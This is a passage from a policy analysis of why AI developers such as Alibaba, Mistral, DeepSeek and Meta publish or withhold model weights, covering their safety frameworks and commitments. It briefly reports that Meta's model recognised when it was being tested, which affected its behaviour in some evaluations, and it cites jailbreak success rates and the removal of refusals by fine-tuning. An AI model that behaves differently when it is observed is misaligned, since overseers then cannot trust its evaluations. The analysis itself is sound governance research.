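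Restricting access to a model may not stop other developers from catching up. Anthropic let only trusted defenders use Mythos Preview, so Zhipu presumably had few of its answers to learn from, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on ExploitBench within five months. Zhipu may have learned from other closed models that were on general sale. If so, restricting one model would do little unless its developer also restricted the next best one, which would cost far more in lost business.

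A distilled model can also do better than the one it learned from. A White House memorandum argued in April that distilled models fall short of the originals. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* replies with the example of Zhipu's earlier GLM 5.1, which people have alleged was distilled from Opus 4.6. In a private test that the paper describes, GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws that the testers had already discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. If the allegation is true, Zhipu must have added something of its own, and cutting off its access to Claude's answers would have slowed it down without holding it below Claude's level.

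## Why developers publish weights and when they stop

How soon people can download a model with a dangerous ability depends partly on whether developers that catch up with the leading models keep publishing their weights. Some publish because they believe people ought to have the weights, and others because they expect to profit. Most companies have both reasons but prefer to talk about the first, so their announcements reveal little about which matters more. If publishing becomes expensive, a developer that does it on principle will accept some loss to continue, while one that does it as part of a business plan will stop once the plan no longer works.

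### How free weights can pay

Publishing a model brings a company prestige but does not pay for training it, Thorbecke points out in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*. The company has to earn money from something else, often computing.

A company that rents out machines or sells chips can gain by giving AI models away. Suppose a business has $100 a month to spend on AI and pays $60 for access to a model and $40 for the machines that run its own software. If the model is free, the business can spend the whole $100 on machines. According to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that programmers who use open Qwen models on their own computers also need cloud computing for their finished products.

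Free models also limit what rivals can charge. Mozilla found that the lowest price for a GPT-4-level model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, though better chips and software must explain part of that. A company that trails the leaders has the most to gain from low prices because it has less income to lose.

Other benefits are harder to measure. Programmers who learn to use a model write tools for it and may later buy its developer's services. Researchers like to see others build on their work, so publishing weights helps with recruiting. A customer that holds the weights does not depend on a foreign supplier, so a company can charge for help running them.

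Each of these benefits can run out:

| What the developer gains | When it has reason to stop |
|---|---|
| Lower prices for rivals' models | It takes the lead and has high prices of its own to protect |
| Programmers who build on its models | Small open models are enough to attract them |
| Sales of cloud services or chips | Customers run the weights on other companies' machines |
| Recruits | Money or computing power matters more to researchers than publishing |
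| Customers who want independence | They will accept a hosted service in their own country |

### What separates a principle from a plan

Unless someone can enforce it, a developer's founding document is weak evidence that the developer will keep publishing weights. OpenAI has had "open" in its name from the start, but it published no open-weight language model between 2019 and 2025.

Licences are more informative about a developer's motives. Apache 2.0 and MIT let a competitor sell access to the model without paying the developer, so a company that chooses one of them for its best model gives up income it could have protected. But a permissive licence on a weak model gives up very little, so the models a company holds back also matter. If it publishes everything except the model that customers would pay most for, publishing is probably part of its business plan.

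The best evidence of why a developer publishes weights is what it does when openness starts to hurt its commercial interests, for instance when investors want a return or a competitor resells its work. Even then, a company that withholds a model's weights may do so for safety, and one that keeps publishing may hope to profit later.

### Alibaba and OpenAI

Alibaba has mostly published its smaller models and sold access to the larger ones. Its first open models, released in August 2023, had 7 billion weights, and it kept larger versions closed, according to Dân Việt's *Alibaba thách thức Meta với mô hình AI mã nguồn mở mới*. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users needed Alibaba's permission to use even these small models. By March 2025, people could download Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights, but not Qwen2.5-Max, Plus or Turbo, according to Journal du Net's *QwQ-32B,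 Qwen Max… Quel modèle Alibaba Cloud pour quel usage ?* (2025).

In April 2026, Alibaba launched three closed models within three days, and some observers feared that it was abandoning open weights. Jordamøn traces the change to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max became what he calls the first major Qwen model without open weights. That date seems too late, at least for language models, because Qwen2.5-Max was already closed in the March 2025 list. The retreat is clearer in video, where Alibaba published versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its Wan model under Apache 2.0 but has sold versions 2.5 to 2.7 only as a service. People downloaded the open versions more than 30 million times.

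Alibaba says it will keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes", and it has roughly done so. In November 2026 it launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without weights and promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. This fits Alibaba's goal of making $100 billion a year from its cloud business within five years, since small models attract programmers, who then have a reason to pay for the large ones. Alibaba also strengthened Qwen4-Max's security after several incidents raised worries about hacking with open-weight models. But safety is unlikely to be the main reason for withholding the weights, because Alibaba was holding back its Max models long before those incidents.

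OpenAI similarly published a weaker model and kept stronger ones, such as o3, behind its own interfaces. The larger gpt-oss model, released in August 2025, was about as capable as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper closed models, according to The Vanguard's *OpenAI GPT OSS Open Model Release Marks Major Shift*. OpenAI gave up income by choosing the Apache licence, but only on this weaker model. The licence let IBM offer gpt-oss-120b on its own platform at once, as Ruiz and Patel announced in *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*.

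OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter in defence of open weights but has kept its flagship models closed since. Its list of releases from 22 September to 4 November 2026 includes several versions of GPT-6 and an image generator, but no new open-weight model. OpenAI has a strong safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep the most capable of these models, Astra, closed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because OpenAI was already selling its best models as a service, it avoided the difficult choice that such a model would have posed for a developer committed to publishing its best work.

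### Mistral

Mistral is a harder case because it also sells what it presents as a principle. Pierre Stock, one of its vice-presidents, said in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that everyone should have tools to defend themselves against hackers, and that nobody could easily cut off a model once copies were all over the internet. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder, said in the same article that some customers had limited or no access to closed models for their defence work, and that Mistral could give them a model they own. Its customers include the French armed forces ministry, which has obvious reasons not to depend on an American supplier.

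Mistral's licences have become stricter for its largest models. It published Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, and in March 2026 Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* cited the same licence as evidence of its "commitment to open, accessible, and customizable AI". Large 4, published in October 2026, uses Mistral's own licence. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, customers may retrain the model and use it commercially, but companies must buy a separate licence to offer it to others as a service.

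The new terms protect Mistral's income without breaking its promise of independence. A bank can still run Large 4 on its own machines indefinitely, but a cloud company can no longer legally rent the model out and keep all the money. A developer that only wanted everyone to have the model would have had little reason to add that condition, since most people need an inference provider to run a model this large.

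Mistral also withholds a specialised variant from public download and provides it to selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense. Mistral concedes that even the public version could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted its safeguards accordingly. It also does not publish everything needed to rebuild its models. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information about that model's training data.

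Still, Mistral published its flagship about when it had promised to, soon after raising €3 billion from investors who will expect a return. But it has not yet had to choose between openness and a commanding lead. Mistral says Large 4 scores highest among Western open-weight models on a general index of ability, but below the best Chinese ones. If Mistral had the best model in the world, customers might accept a hosted version in a French data centre, and Mistral would give up far more by publishing the weights.

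### DeepSeek

Of these four companies, DeepSeek comes closest to treating openness as a principle. In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one." He thought that secrecy could hold off competitors only for a while and that the company's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning. When the interviewer noted that OpenAI and Mistral had moved from open to closed models, Liang answered, "We will not change to closed source."

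DeepSeek's funding made this position easier for Liang to take. Its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for its research, and Liang said that money had never been the problem. He also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, so his principle had not been tested. Some of his reasons were practical, such as recruiting and the hope that other companies would build products on DeepSeek's models.

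His position became harder in May 2026, when DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. It raised 50 billion yuan, of which Liang supplied 40 per cent, according to The Low Down. Fortune (2026) reports that the other backers included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state investment fund. Minutes of a four-hour investor meeting leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed that they are genuine, as Linas's Newsletter notes, so the account of the meeting below is somewhat uncertain.

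Liang reportedly told the investors that openness and profit were compatible. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* explains that companies that run DeepSeek's models on their own machines pay it nothing, but many businesses would rather pay to use its API. DeepSeek calculated in early 2025 that its R1 model could bring in $562,027 on an average day, for a profit of 545 per cent over the cost of running it. That implies running costs of about $87,000 a day, excluding research and training.

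DeepSeek's releases have matched what Liang said. In April 2026, it published previews of V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash under the MIT licence. V4-Pro was then the largest open-weight model, with 1.6 trillion weights, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. It cost $3.48 per million tokens of output on DeepSeek's service, against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first such increase for an open model. In September, it published the weights of its next model, V4.1-Flash, under the same licence and lowered its API prices. Keeping those weights private would have made high prices easier to maintain, because nobody else could have run the model for less.

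A tougher test would be a larger model that clearly beats what competitors sell. DeepSeek is retiring V4-Pro from its own service and plans to replace it with V4.1-Pro. Liang's wording seems to have softened. In 2024 he ruled out closed models, but he told the investors only that DeepSeek was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Fortune mentions a pledge to keep developing open-source models, which DeepSeek could honour by publishing its small ones, as Alibaba does. The decision may not be Liang's alone. China's commerce ministry proposed in October requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, though Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, report that approval for open-source technology would be automatic.

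### Bargaining with each kind of developer

Commercial developers should be easier to bargain with than others, because an agreement can change what they earn. Alibaba would lose little by promising not to publish models above some level of danger, since it already sells access to its best model instead of publishing the weights. But that policy could change if the market does.

Suppose a company earns $50 million a year from a closed flagship model. If it published the weights, it would lose that income but gain $30 million a year in cloud sales, so it keeps the model closed. Then a competitor publishes an equally good model, and the company's flagship income falls to $10 million. Publishing would now leave the company $20 million a year better off, although its model is as dangerous as before. To keep the weights closed, an agreement would have to make publication cost the company more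 than $20 million a year. These figures are invented, but the reversal is realistic. OpenAI returned to open weights after six years, Mistral published Large 3 under a permissive licence after a period when people described the company as having closed, and Meta has moved both towards and away from open weights.

Other signatories therefore shouldn't treat a developer's decision to keep its flagship model closed as a commitment not to publish weights later. They could ask a commercial developer to give notice before it changes its policy, and base the size of its deposit on what it would gain from publishing when its incentive to do so was strongest.

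A developer that publishes weights on principle is easier to predict. If DeepSeek always publishes its best model, defenders know that they have only until its next release to prepare. But fines and lost customers will do less to change its mind, and it may not share the other signatories' fears. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of advanced AI never came up in Liang's four hours with investors. That could reflect what investors ask about, but it gives no sign that he is looking for reasons to withhold a model.

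However, principled developers can accept safety limits. Tang Jie of Zhipu defends openness more strongly than most, but his company held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work. Zhipu sells subscriptions, so its motives are mixed too. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that routinely publishes its models, is a purer example. It helped train the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, whose weights are public.

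EleutherAI limited the knowledge in its models and Zhipu delayed the release of its weights, and neither had to give up its principle. Tang objects to people losing AI they already rely on, which a delay before publication doesn't cause. Negotiators could probably get a developer like this to agree to tests, filtering and a waiting period, but they would have much more trouble getting it to accept a rule that keeps some weights closed for good.

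## Meta as a member of safety bodies and a publisher of weights

Meta is a good test of whether safety pledges affect what a company publishes. It has signed all three government pledges described earlier and joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, while publishing some of the most widely used open-weight models. In April 2026 it launched a flagship model without releasing the weights, and six months later it published the weights for a version of it.

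### From Llama to Muse

| Date | Model | Weights | Safety commitment around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | For approved researchers, though copies soon leaked | None of the three pledges yet |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Public | White House commitments, three days later |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Public | Frontier Model Forum and Seoul commitments, two months earlier |
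| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Public | First safety framework, two months earlier |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Second version of the framework, one day earlier |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | None |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Public | Plan for directors to approve safety criteria, the same day |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Public | White House accord, two weeks earlier |

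Meta's research lab developed the first Llama, but a team closer to the company's products developed Llama 2 and 3, as Meta's vice-president of AI research explained in Computer Weekly's *Executive interview*. In a July 2024 letter published with Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg defended openness as good business. He argued that giving Llama away did not hurt Meta's income because the company did not rely on selling access to models, according to Fortune (2025). He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed technology the way its apps depend on Apple's phones.

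Zuckerberg was more guarded a year later, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that AI more capable than people would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

Meta's commercial position had changed too. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) wrote in *Meta Superintelligence* that Meta's "real wake-up call" was losing its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek. According to *Life After Llama*, critics also alleged that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmark questions. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Zuckerberg became more cautious about openness while Meta was spending heavily to catch up.

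Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group, on 8 April 2026. Fortune (2026) pointed out that people could use it in Meta's app but only selected partners had API access, which made it more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Zuckerberg still promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

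### What the Frontier Model Forum requires

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. They required members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and contribute to the Forum's joint work. None of these requirements concerns the release of weights. Meta was already known for Llama when it joined in May 2024, and two months later it published its largest model yet.

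In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Each member still decides for itself what to release.

Membership might still have influenced Meta informally, since Meta's safety staff could learn how other companies test their models. But a member that wanted Meta to delay a model would have had to persuade the company, because the Forum's conditions gave nobody a right to object.

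### How Meta rewrote its safety framework

The Seoul commitments also required Meta to publish a safety framework, which it did on 3 February 2025, a week before the deadline. On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced it with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which includes a log of the changes.

Meta made its main test stricter. It originally asked mostly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the model would be an essential, controlling factor. Now it asks whether the model would "substantially contribute", meaning that it would be a material factor. A model that can explain a difficult laboratory step as well as a hired expert could might pass the first test, because the expert is another way to get that help, but it could fail the second.

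The new wording also weakens the argument that a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. Meta now considers outcomes that people could not bring about with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so another company's open-weight model does not change the baseline. Rival models can still affect the decision, because Meta compares each new model with similar ones and considers incidents involving them when it estimates the remaining risk.

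The test became stricter, but the consequences of failing it became milder. In the first version, the instruction was "Do not release" for a high-risk model and "Stop" for a critical-risk one. These are now "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". Meta may go ahead at either level if it shows that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

Whether safeguards can do that depends on how Meta releases the model. For a closed model, Meta tests them against people who can only send requests, including those who use sophisticated tricks. For an open-weight model, it also considers attackers who can train the model further. Meta promises to fine-tune such a model itself in the relevant dangerous field to estimate the most the model could do. Few open-weight developers have committed in writing to this kind of worst-case fine-tuning test.

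For hacking, Meta starts with simple challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75 per cent of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and runs harder tests. Even a model with a 13 per cent chance of solving each challenge on a single attempt would reach this threshold, because its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75 per cent. To confirm the high rating, the model would have to do something like break into a realistic company network without setting off an alert.

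The biological criteria are weaker. Meta's example uses BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. A model above the moderate level must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under typical attacks. Meta says it may require more for riskier releases. Publishing weights should count as riskier, because further training can remove refusals almost completely, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss.

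Meta is fairly open about the limits of monitoring, and lists better methods of monitoring models after deployment among the areas that need more research. It promises to look for malicious hacking "across our products", but a copy running on someone else's machine is outside those products. It also plans to revise the framework by observing how people use its models, which is difficult when they use them privately.

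### Why Muse Spark stayed closed

Meta concluded that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would probably reach the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the safeguards that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The model refuses dangerous requests, and Meta looks for persistent misuse and monitors suspicious users over time. If Meta had released the weights, only the refusals would have remained, and users could have removed them.

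The refusals had weaknesses even on Meta's own service. The deployed system refused 98 per cent of BioTIER requests. But on a broader test of forbidden requests, an attacker that adapted its approach over several messages succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time against Muse Spark and 31.7 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6. A company that can see repeated attempts can block the account, which makes up for some of this difference.

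Wang later gave safety as a reason for keeping the model closed. He told Bloomberg that it had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology, according to TelecomLive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*. His account fits the safety report, but in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta summarised its biological safeguards in a sentence and did not give biological risk as a reason for withholding the weights.

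Meta also had commercial reasons for the closed release in April. It had spent billions of dollars on a new laboratory, Llama 4 had disappointed people, and a competitive closed model gave Meta something to sell. By July it was offering Muse Spark 1.1 through an API, which weakened Zuckerberg's old argument that Meta did not need to sell access. Safety and commerce both favoured a closed release, so the decision is not evidence of which mattered more.

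Meta changed its framework's instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" the day before it launched a model that it judged would be high-risk without safeguards. Meta may have prepared the change and the launch together, but a rule does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it the day before a launch.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta's follow-up found signs that this affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. Such test awareness is more worrying for an open release than for a closed one, because Meta cannot withdraw published weights if a model behaves worse in use than it did in tests.

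### What Meta tested and held back in October

In April, Meta put the hacking risk of its closed model Muse Spark in the lowest category, partly because the model completed none of ten scenarios in the benchmark that Irregular later used on GLM-5.3. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, again rated the model high-risk before safeguards, apparently now for hacking as well as biology and chemistry.

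A month later, Zuckerberg promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) put it. Meta published them 66 days later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model further safety training to suit use outside the company's own controls. On release, Meta wrote that the model had "strong safeguards" and had met the thresholds for release.

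If the new model was as capable in biology as its predecessors, Meta had two main ways to justify that conclusion under the April framework. It could have shown that the safeguards held up when a skilled attacker trained the model further. Or it could have trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible and found that even this copy would not contribute substantially to an attack. The first result would be a notable advance, given how easily people have undone other models' safeguards. The second would mean Meta's view of the danger had changed since April.

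The announcement does not say which of these Meta relied on. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". It also mentions a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, a new name that suggests Meta had revised its rules for a second time in about six months.

In its April framework, Meta promises to update a model's safety report promptly when the model moves from a closed deployment to an open release, but the framework does not require Meta to publish the full report before the release. Muse Spark's report came out 20 days after the launch. A similar delay would matter more for Muse Spark Open, because people would already have the weights if a critic found a serious mistake in the report.

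Meta did not release the weights of a more advanced model, Muse Wonder. Wang said that the company generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. In a September interview, Zuckerberg had criticised laboratories for "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*. Meta's decision does not quite contradict his criticism, because customers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API. But Meta's policy is now much like Alibaba's, as both companies let people download good models and sell access to their best one.

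The licences also support a commercial explanation. Meta released the small Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 but attached its own licence to the much larger Muse Spark Open, which is free for many developers and has "limited commercial terms". Meta also had less to lose by publishing this model than by publishing a leading one. In Meta's own table of results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test, while Kimi K3, which was already available to download, scored 85. That result suggests that the release added fairly little risk in programming, but not necessarily in biology.

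Competition with China seems to have been a large part of the decision. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg presented open models as essential to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Wang wants the centre of open-source AI to stay in the United States. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated the August announcement as another attempt to rescue a struggling AI strategy.

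### The plan for independent directors

Under Meta's April framework, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign a model's risk level, and either can approve its deployment. The director works under the chief AI officer, who has an interest in launching the company's models. The board oversees compliance in general but does not judge individual models.

Under Zuckerberg's August plan, independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review each release. This would make it harder for managers to loosen a threshold just before a launch. It would also help Meta set up the board committee that the White House accord calls for.

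For open weights, the directors' review would be useful only if Meta had to wait for it before publishing them. Zuckerberg also controls most of the shareholders' votes, so directors who repeatedly blocked models he wanted to publish might lose their seats. The announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention the directors or whether they had approved the criteria by then.

### Whether a pledge changed any release

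Meta's pledges have clearly changed what it documents. It published its first framework on time, and its report on Muse Spark contains far more than the 2023 commitments required, including results that reflect badly on the model. However, Meta has refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which other developers have signed.

A release that a pledge prevented is much harder to find. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B soon after joining the Forum and signing the Seoul commitments, and Llama 4 soon after publishing its framework. Those models may have been safe enough under Meta's rules, in which case Meta kept its pledges without giving anything up.

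The closed launch of Muse Spark is the nearest example of a safety commitment affecting Meta's decision to release weights. If Wang's account is right, a safety finding helped keep the weights private, and Meta made that finding through a process it had promised to set up, so the Seoul pledge would deserve some indirect credit. But the finding did not keep later versions closed once Meta had stronger reasons to publish. By October, Meta wanted to compete with Chinese open models and had a better model to sell, and it released weights from the same family after extra safety training.

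Security concerns probably affected when Meta published and which model it chose, but commercial interests seem to explain the overall pattern better than the pledges do. The full report on Muse Spark Open could change that judgement. If it shows that Meta trained a copy of the model for dangerous biology and found little added danger, the framework had a real effect before the release. If it mostly reports how often the ordinary version refuses requests, Meta will have published the weights without the evidence its April rules called for.

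Other developers negotiating with Meta could ask it for two fairly modest changes: to publish the full report before the weights, and to wait, say, 90 days before any loosening of its framework takes effect. With a 90-day wait, the April revision would not have applied to Muse Spark until July.

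## Chinese developers and their safety commitments

Meta has signed the main international safety pledges, but most of its Chinese rivals have not. Of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, only Zhipu has joined the Seoul commitments. However, at least three of the four have made separate promises in China. All four also operate under a government that regulates AI services closely while encouraging companies to publish weights.

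### Who has signed what

AGORA lists sixteen original Seoul signatories, of which Zhipu was the only Chinese company. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that more Chinese firms signing at the Paris summit the following month could help build toward a worldwide industry consensus. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined just before the summit opened. There were 20 signatories by September 2025, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by the Chinese state research institute CAICT. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among them.

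CAICT also drafted the main domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The first 17 companies to sign included Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek (translated as "DeepQuest" in the English copy). Moonshot was not among them but may have joined later, since CAICT counted 22 signatories by January 2026.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | Published safety framework of its own |
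|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed | None by late 2025 |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Signed | None by late 2025 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Signed in May 2024 | Signed | None by late 2025; co-wrote general guidance in 2026 |
| Moonshot | Not signed | Not among the first 17 | None by late 2025 |

The last column relies on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which listed twelve companies with published frameworks in late 2025, none of them Chinese. Zhipu had promised at Seoul to publish one by February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI made the same promise, though they joined only days before the deadline. Western signatories including Mistral also missed it. Zhipu's later work with Concordia AI only partly makes up for the missing framework, because it offers guidance to open-weight developers in general without committing Zhipu to particular thresholds.

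Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad agreement that it could be done safely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compared eight leading developers and found no other company leader who had signed. But Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, has said that the company's goal is superintelligence and self-improving AI, according to Colville. Zhang may have signed out of real concern, but Zhipu has not adopted the statement's position as company policy.

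### What the Chinese signatories promise

The 2024 text has six commitments. Companies promise to appoint someone responsible for AI safety, test models before releasing or updating them, protect data, secure their infrastructure, tell the public about a model's abilities and limits, and do safety research. In July 2025, CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, published a successor, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. It added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a request that companies prevent misuse of AI in high-risk situations. It also dropped a reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents.

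AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the 2024 Chinese commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones. The two are similar on testing and transparency, but the Chinese texts omit the clause that could stop a company from releasing a model.

| Subject | Seoul, 2024 | China, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Assess severe risks before deployment | Red-team before each release or update |
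| Limits | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Set "realistic" risk baselines |
| Releasing a model above the limit | Promise not to, if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough | No such promise |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Adopt "appropriate" safety measures |
| Checks by outsiders | Explain how outsiders take part, if at all | Accept oversight by "all stakeholders" |

The tests also have a different emphasis. Chinese signatories prioritize testing large models for general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and for performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could therefore test thoroughly for bad medical advice without finding out whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

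Both versions include the clause on open models. It goes further than the Seoul text but lets each company decide what is appropriate. Zhipu's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 would presumably qualify, as would a few days of refusal training that users could undo in an afternoon. The clause does not require signatories to run a worst-case fine-tuning test or wait for anyone else's approval.

### Who checks compliance

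CAICT drafted the commitments and works with signatories to carry them out, mainly through disclosure and testing. It also runs the alliance's secretariat. In July 2025, 18 companies published accounts of what they had done under the six original commitments. Such accounts can show that a company has a safety team, but they are less useful for judging a particular release unless the company also publishes its test results. Neither version of the commitments sets a penalty for breaking them.

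The alliance also runs a safety benchmark, which covers forbidden content, data security and ethics. For tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold of ability, CAICT's report uses American examples, namely the Frontier Model Forum and METR's work with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAICT does recognise that open models are easier to misuse, that harm from them arises along a complicated chain of developers and users, and that simple protections on a company's servers are hard to apply to that chain.

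In effect, a government institute monitors Chinese signatories' commitments, while none monitored Meta's after it signed at Seoul. But the institute has so far collected evidence mostly about company procedures and forbidden content. That evidence would do little to help a foreign government or company decide whether DeepSeek could safely publish a model that was very good at hacking.

### Rules for public services

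Chinese companies have less freedom when they offer a model to the public as a service. Before launching a generative AI service, they must complete a safety assessment and file with the authorities. They must also add visible and hidden labels to what the model produces. These duties apply to whoever provides the service, so if a company uploads weights and someone else puts them into an app, the app's operator is responsible for meeting them.

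The authorities enforce these rules. The Chinese law firm Merits & Tree (2026) summarises a campaign by the cyberspace regulator against problems including unfiled models, weak content filters and missing labels. In its first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents and about 26,000 accounts. They also removed nine open-source datasets, a tiny number by comparison, which shows that the regulator is willing to take down openly shared material.

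Only some of the companies' responses could still have an effect after a model's weights are released. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its system for recognising known material, and Zhipu built a model to review text and images. Both measures protect a hosted service but not a downloaded copy of the model. DeepSeek added programs that look for anomalies while it collects and prepares training data, and any effect on the model would remain in the published weights. The campaign's second phase targets disinformation, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to children. A model could pass checks for all of these and still be dangerous if someone removed its refusals.

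TC260, the standards committee that leads work on China's AI Safety Governance Framework, has given some attention to open models. The framework's first version came out in September 2024 and the third in September 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than binding law. TC260's advice on the duties of open-source developers, which Tse and colleagues cite, is also only a recommendation, so a developer remains free to publish.

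### Official support for openness, and its possible limits

The regulator that polices AI services also promotes open models. It co-hosts the World Internet Conference, which met in Wuzhen from 2 to 5 November 2026 with open source as its main theme. Premier Li Qiang told delegates that open source would help countries share the benefits of AI. On the second day, ministers from 20 countries, including Kazakhstan, South Africa and Iran, agreed to cooperate more closely on open source. Colville thinks promoting open source is useful to the Communist Party both technologically and ideologically. He worries that if officials treat openness as inherently Chinese, people in the industry will become defensive about its dangers.

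Despite support for openness, Beijing has considered the limits on foreign access that Popa described in July 2026. The researcher Mark Witzke told the South China Morning Post that as open models approached the hacking and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China might decide they were "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form" (Shen, 2026).

China would struggle to restrict foreign access to models whose weights are published. If a company put a model on ModelScope for Chinese users only, one of them could send the file abroad within hours. To keep China's best models from foreigners, Beijing would have to stop companies from publishing them or allow only organisations it trusted to download them. Either policy would also reduce the risk of misuse, even if officials adopted it to protect China's technological lead.

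The commerce ministry's October draft, the only concrete proposal so far, would mostly preserve the current freedom to publish, because approval for open-source technology would reportedly be automatic. But it would also create a procedure that Beijing could tighten later by making approval discretionary.

### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of its R1 model in the supplement to a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, about eight months after it released the weights. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o, and gave a higher rating to the model combined with the filters on DeepSeek's service. It also acknowledged that people could weaken a public model's protections by training it further. These admissions were useful but came too late to inform the decision to release the weights, and the higher rating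 does not apply to copies run without the filters. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also finds gaps in what the company has said about its training data. For V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1, the company did not make clear which data it had collected from the web itself and which came from existing datasets.

DeepSeek has apparently done more testing than it has published. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the company had evaluated its models internally for "frontier risks". The newspaper noted that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce the findings of such tests. If the report is right, DeepSeek already has the people and methods for part of what an agreement would require, but would still need to show the results to someone outside the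 company.

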